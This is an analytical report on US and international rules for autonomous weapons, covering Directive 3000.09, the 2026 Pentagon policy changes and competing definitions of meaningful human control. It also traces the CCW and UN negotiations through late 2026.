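If a pilot marks a truck and a jammer then cuts the link, both versions of the directive allow the drone to fly on and hit the truck. Both list terminal guidance towards a selected target as a permitted function of semi-autonomous weapons, so the drone needs no senior review. The rules on time and area still apply if the truck drives off. If searching for it takes the drone beyond what the commander intended, the drone must stop or get operator input, and without a link it can only stop. The directive does not require the drone to recognise a driver who climbs out and surrenders.

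Suppose the drone reaches the place, finds no truck, and detects a missile launcher that nobody knew about. If it is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon, it must not attack the launcher, however valuable the target. Under the 2023 version of the directive, commanders must use each weapon in line with its approval. They also need specific approval before they modify one into an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, even if the change is only new software installed in the field.

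A drone approved as an autonomous weapon may attack the launcher with or without a working link, because the approval covers a weapon that selects targets without further intervention by an operator. The human judgment has to come earlier, from the officials who approved the design and the commander who chose the area, the time and the kinds of target. The drone must still stop if it can't stay within those limits. An attack that meets these conditions complies with the directive, even though no human is in the loop during the attack.

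So an American drone's permission to attack a new target depends on what its makers built it to do and what the Pentagon approved, not on whether it has lost its link. An enemy can't turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by jamming it. This protects against the erosion Singer feared, but only as long as the Pentagon keeps approving semi-autonomous drones and accepts that they will miss some targets.

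### "Always in the loop"

Officials have described the rules in much more absolute terms than the directive itself does. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive does not require a human to always be in the loop.

The same month, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The first claim could be true in a weak sense, if the critical decision is to activate the weapon. But a person also makes that decision before a Harpy takes off, and hardly anyone would say the Harpy has a human in the loop. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx, unless the official did not count their software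 as AI.

These statements may describe current practice fairly well. The Air Force promises that an operator will decide on every weapon release from its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which is stricter than anything in the directive. But a practice that officials describe to reporters can change without anyone amending a rule.

Keeping a person in the loop also doesn't prevent mistakes caused by bad information. In the early days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school because reportedly outdated data listed it as a military facility, according to NOTUS. A person who approves a strike based on the same data will probably make the same mistake.

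### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures American forces use to choose what to attack. It did not announce or publish the new version, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the document and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It envisions a move to "on the loop" systems, in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

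That is in tension with the assurances officials gave the same month, but it isn't an order to build or use such weapons, because the chapter concerns the future and uses the word "may". Elsewhere the document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions shaped by AI but doesn't provide them, according to Bloomberg's report.

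The doctrine doesn't replace the directive. Even if planners expect autonomous weapons to become necessary, each weapon must still pass testing and, unless it is exempt, the senior review. The doctrine is better evidence of what military planners expect in the future than of what they are allowed to do now.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. It does not specify how the rules on human judgment, lost links or senior review should change.

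Parts of the memorandum point towards looser rules. It aims to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review that a weapon must pass twice is an obvious candidate for removal. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it.

Other parts of the memorandum could justify tighter rules. It requires all AI that the national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct an autonomous drone that has lost its link. If the Pentagon took the definition literally, it would have to bring back something like the 2012 sentence and extend it to autonomous weapons. It could also interpret the definition as requiring only that people can correct the software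 between missions, which would change very little.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, how the department would stop enemies from manipulating the weapons, and what protected civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff who worked on civilian harm.

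Gallego's most original concern was that an enemy might cause an accident on purpose. If an enemy tricked an American weapon into killing people in an allied country, that ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would help the enemy more than shooting down many drones. Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS published its article that month.

The deadline for the update was 3 September. As of early December 2026, public sources show no sign of an updated text or an announcement that one exists. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Either way, the 2023 version is the latest one outsiders can read, and they can't tell what has changed, if anything. Withholding a finished update would be a departure from 2023, when the department published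 the directive and, in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, presented it as part of its commitment to being a transparent leader.

### Putting the rules into law

Congress could limit how far the Pentagon can rewrite its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would ban the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some of the directive's testing rules would become law, and the Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

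The bill uses the directive's phrase and, like the directive, doesn't define it. Still, putting even a vague standard into law would stop the defence secretary from deleting it. The reporting duty may matter more, because if Congress learned of every unintended attack, it could decide for itself whether the level of human judgment had been appropriate. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions about force. But he was not especially worried about the update itself, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

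The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July. The full Senate and the House of Representatives also have to approve the rules.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots, led by a four-star general or admiral. He argued that the Pentagon's procedures were too slow to keep up with changes in warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A team called Project Agincourt is planning the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon is to send the President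 its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

The command doesn't exist yet, and accounts differ on what it needs from Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the President can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the plan in the defence bill as shaky. The memo allows for the possibility that this support fails, since Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

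The memo describes the command's mission as building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The passages that Vincent quotes don't mention human control, but that isn't worrying in itself, because the directive would apply to this command as it does to any other. Under the 2023 version, the command's head could ask for a new autonomous weapon but couldn't approve one that needs the senior review. The three officials who can approve it are outside the command, so the people under pressure to field such weapons quickly don't decide whether they are ready.

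Hegseth, however, proposed the command, and the President has also told him to rewrite the directive. If he leaves the senior review as it is, the command may have to wait for approvals that its planners would rather avoid. He could shorten the wait by widening the exemptions, and one exemption added in the 2023 revision already covers a great deal.

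## The proposed treaty rule of meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that requires meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. It would apply to every country that joined it and would be harder to change than Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US defence department and can be rewritten by the defence secretary. Diplomats have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

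### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group replied that the promise meant little until the government explained what kind of control, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The group used the word "meaningful" to rule out the kind of operator DiNapoli complains about, who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on.

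The group's early papers listed what meaningful human control would require. The operator needs to know about the target area, why a particular target was suggested and the weapon's likely effects. He has to start the attack by a deliberate act, and the people responsible have to answer for the outcome. Whether he must also approve every shot depends on how many shots one "attack" can include, which the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify.

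### Four accounts of control

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, sets out three conditions for such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, well enough for the operators to control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a standard that fits the way people already use weapons. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea what their bombs would hit, so a very strict definition would also rule out much older weapons.

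The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A machine can meet these conditions when nobody is steering it, and can fail them when someone is steering it with a joystick, if it responds badly to what the operator wants or the operator doesn't understand it.

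Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks the debate focuses too much on the person at the end of the process. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes a fighter pilot who drops guided bombs on a target that other people have found, studied and approved. He may never see the target, and he relies on their estimate of the harm to civilians. His bombs are not autonomous, yet he alone hardly has meaningful control over the attack. Ekelhof argues that a military exercises control through the whole targeting process, from the commander's objectives to the choice of weapon and the planning of the mission. The drawback is that people at each stage may rely on those before them. Over Kosovo, for example, nobody caught the wrong coordinates until a weapons officer saw a steeple.

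Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, how long and where they operate, and how many attacks they make. It would also require supervision by someone who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

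The targets would have to be military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers. Unlike a warship, the bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may be full of ordinary passengers again when the weapon strikes.

### Ten minutes over an empty sea

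Suppose a warship expects a missile attack. The captain checks that the sea and sky are empty, then switches on an automatic defence system for ten minutes. It may fire only at incoming missiles. They arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, but an officer can turn the system off.

The captain meets Horowitz and Scharre's conditions for control, provided the navy tested the system and trained the crew, because he made a conscious decision and knew what was around him. Ekelhof's approach would also consider the people ashore who wrote the rules of engagement and set the criteria for recognising a missile. The captain's use of the system meets all of the ICRC's limits.

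For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, an empty sky isn't enough to give the captain meaningful control. He wants to stop missiles, not everything that flies fast, so a system that would also fire at an airliner follows his reasons only while no airliner is present. Either the software has to tell missiles from airliners or the crew has to keep airliners away, since the conditions for control apply to the people and the machine together.

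How Article 36's phrase applies depends on what counts as one attack. The captain controls the attack if the whole ten minutes count as one, but nobody does if each interception is a separate attack. Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, warned in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks that a broader concept of an "attack" would leave people making fewer legal judgments.

Because the system switches off after ten minutes, one look at the radar screen can be enough for the captain to rule out an airliner arriving while it is on. An airliner at 900 kilometres per hour covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes. If the radar shows no aircraft within 150 kilometres of the defended area, no airliner at that speed can get there in time. If the captain left the system on for an hour, he would need a clear sky out to 900 kilometres, much further than a ship's radar can detect.

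If the interception happens over a city, wreckage may kill people. A missile heading for the city would probably kill more, so the captain could reasonably decide in advance to intercept every one. He still has control by Horowitz and Scharre's conditions if he knows enough to make that judgment, and by Ekelhof's if someone in the process has estimated the harm. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy, because a system that fires over a crowded district when it could have waited two seconds and fired over a river does not respond to something the captain cares about. The ICRC's 2021 position suggests using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, which would count against this system. But applying that suggestion strictly would leave the city exposed to the missiles in order to protect people from wreckage.

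**Human targets.** Suppose the system's targets are people in small boats, not missiles. The ICRC would ban it however well the captain understood it, so this part of its position rests on a judgment about risk rather than a test of control. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Tracking would also fail with the software now known to be in use, because it doesn't recognise a surrender. Horowitz and Scharre don't exclude human targets in principle, but a captain who can't tell who is surrendering hardly knows enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. Ekelhof's account gives the least guidance, because planners may have chosen the area and type of target with great care and still nobody in the process would see a person surrender.

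Suppose the system is over empty sea again but has no off switch, so it always runs for its full ten minutes. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions don't include intervention after launch, and crews can't recall many existing missiles either. The system still meets the tracing condition, and it meets the tracking condition if its software responds to changes by itself, but it doesn't meet the ICRC's demand for supervision. An off switch would add little protection for distant airliners during those ten minutes, but it would matter if the system malfunctioned or the ship had to launch a rescue helicopter.

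| Account | Empty sea | City below | Human targets | No off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, if each interception is an attack | No control | No control | No control | No control |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | Control, if the captain can judge the harm | Very doubtful | Control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if people or software would spare an airliner | Control only if the system takes account of people below | No control with current software | Control, if the software responds to changes |
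| Ekelhof | Control | Control, if planners estimated the harm | Unclear | Control |
| ICRC | Within its limits | Doubtful | Banned | Outside its limits |

Only the strictest reading of "meaningful human control", Article 36's phrase, requires a person to judge every shot. A treaty based on any of the other readings could allow automatic missile defence at sea. The readings differ most on weapons that attack people, and the wording of a treaty would make the most difference there.

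### The case for a binding rule

Both sides of the legal dispute accept that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions.

Supporters of a treaty argue that these duties become too vague when a machine chooses the target. The person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where, according to the Turkish news site Anews. He has to judge a range of possible attacks instead of a particular one, and the wider the range, the less reliably his judgment applies to the attack that actually happens. Existing law doesn't set a limit on this range, so each government decides for itself. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches" during preparations for the November conference,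 according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control. To convict someone of a war crime, a court usually needs proof that they intended it or at least knew of the danger. If a drone hits a school in a way that neither its commander nor its programmers could foresee, there may be nobody to convict. A country can still owe compensation, but that does less to make an individual commander careful.

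The ICRC's best argument is for banning autonomous weapons that target people, which it expects to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The police may generally use lethal force only as a last resort, and a sensor that detects a human shape cannot determine whether that condition is met. A flat ban would also be easier to apply than a separate legal assessment of every attack. A soldier could understand it, and a factory would break it by building a drone to attack people on its own, even if no one had used the drone yet.

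In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argued that the rules should be in place before such weapons become a normal part of military practice. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a precedent, since states agreed to it in 1995, before armies had begun using the lasers in war. But blinding lasers had few military uses that other weapons couldn't serve, and inspectors could recognise one. A software update, by contrast, can let a drone make choices previously left to its pilot without changing how it looks from the outside.

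### The case that existing law is enough

The fullest version of the opposing argument is "Out of the Loop" (2013), by Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer. They distinguish whether a weapon is illegal in itself from whether someone uses it illegally. A weapon that nobody can aim at a military target is illegal everywhere. An autonomous weapon that can't recognise civilians may still be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where there are hardly any civilians. A commander who sends the same weapon into a city breaks existing law.

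Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that someone is still responsible when a machine is used, because a person decides whether to use it, where and on what settings. A commander who uses it knowing that it will hit civilians can be guilty of a war crime. They add that the duty to take precautions could require using an autonomous weapon if one were available and would harm fewer civilians without giving up any military advantage. A rule that always required a human decision could then lead to more deaths.

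The United States makes a related argument. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), its delegation proposed weighing the technology's benefits against its risks and cited a 2017 paper on why the United States opposed a ban. The delegation later told the experts that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that existing law didn't require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It argued that governments understood such phrases differently, so turning one into a standard would multiply the interpretations. It preferred to spell out existing duties and the measures that help people meet them.

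The objection to the phrase "meaningful human control" is fair, because any of the five rows of the table could be described that way. A treaty that used the phrase without listing specific limits would let each government choose its own row. The objection doesn't apply to the ICRC's specific bans, which don't depend on what "meaningful" means.

Schmitt and Thurnher are convincing about missile defence over an empty sea, which the ICRC's limits allow anyway. Their case is harder to make for weapons that target people. They can argue that a commander breaks the law by sending a drone that can't recognise surrender to a place where soldiers are likely to surrender. But the commander has to predict before launch whether surrender is likely, and a prosecutor then has to show that the prediction was unreasonable. A ban avoids both problems, though it also forbids some attacks that would have been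 lawful. It still seems worthwhile for weapons that find and attack people on their own, if the main military powers accept it too. The argument for a general rule on "control" is much weaker.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of government experts spent three years drafting what its mandate called "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be binding. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which became "control and human judgment" in the final week of talks. Campaigners noticed the trend, and a side event at the meeting had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

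Much of the final argument was about where to put the word "human". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript rather than an official record, gives the delegates' reasons. Israel thought the old word order suggested that somebody must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that some controls are built into the weapon and so are not human. Pakistan objected that "control" alone could imply that a machine controls itself, when people set its boundaries and time limits and can still switch it off.

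Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Norway, which supported a version of the Irish wording, answered that nobody was asking for constant direct control, but that people must be able to apply a new judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

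Norway's answer deals with most, but not all, of Singapore's objection. In the ten-minute example, no new judgment is needed while the sky stays empty. If an airliner unexpectedly appears after four minutes, the law requires the captain to reconsider, and he needs a way to stop the system. If it appears two seconds before the system fires, he still has that duty and can stop the system in principle, but he has no time to do so. The only way to protect that aircraft is to choose the area, the time and the targeting criteria well beforehand.

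The delegates also disagreed about whether the measures of control were compulsory. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists those in the draft at the start of the week:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess whether an attack is lawful
- limits on the scale, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
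- an assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Israel and Canada regarded such measures as tools to use where appropriate. The ICRC said all of them were needed, though their details could vary, and noted that the draft set no maximum time or area. A later version dropped the explicit limit on the number of engagements. Norway wanted the limit restored because requiring new authorisation after, say, five shots is a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

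The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, though the official date is Friday 4 September. The chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told the UN that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and describes how people exercise them.

In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the requirement but blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, to the weapons' design and development, or to their being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The chairman mentioned a milder replacement for the last of these, under which people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The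 ICRC had already complained that the July draft did not ban targeting people or limit targets to those that are military by nature.

The definition of an autonomous weapon affects which of the drones in Ukraine the text would cover. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman explained before the group adopted the report that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction. A drone that can only follow the truck its pilot marked would therefore probably fall outside the text, even if jamming leaves nobody able to stop it. The text would cover a drone that can also search for a truck on its own, even if its pilots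 never used that function.

States accepted the wording without agreeing on its legal effect. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard, and said the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The American delegate wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch considered the same text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, which 76 states supported by then.

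### The October vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Of the UN's 193 members, 163 voted in favour. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists the five countries that voted against it as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The committee's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, also passed by a large majority, with 164 votes to 5 and 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But that resolution only asked for a report, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the following year's resolution led to consultations instead of negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed a mandate to negotiate.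 By 2026 about as many countries were willing to vote for negotiations as had voted for a report in 2023, but the United States, which had not opposed the 2023 resolution, was now against. Such resolutions don't create binding law and can't force a CCW member to accept a protocol.

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not succeed. The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on how the law of war applies to these weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

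Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She said the path to such a treaty was "not closed," according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the members have agreed to produce an instrument and not just hold more discussions, but any of them can still insist that it be voluntary. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

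Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference. They could negotiate one through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Governments have worked outside the CCW before, to agree the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That route would allow much stricter rules on human control, but the United States and Russia could stay out, as they did with both bans. Members can also leave such treaties when a threat grows. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.
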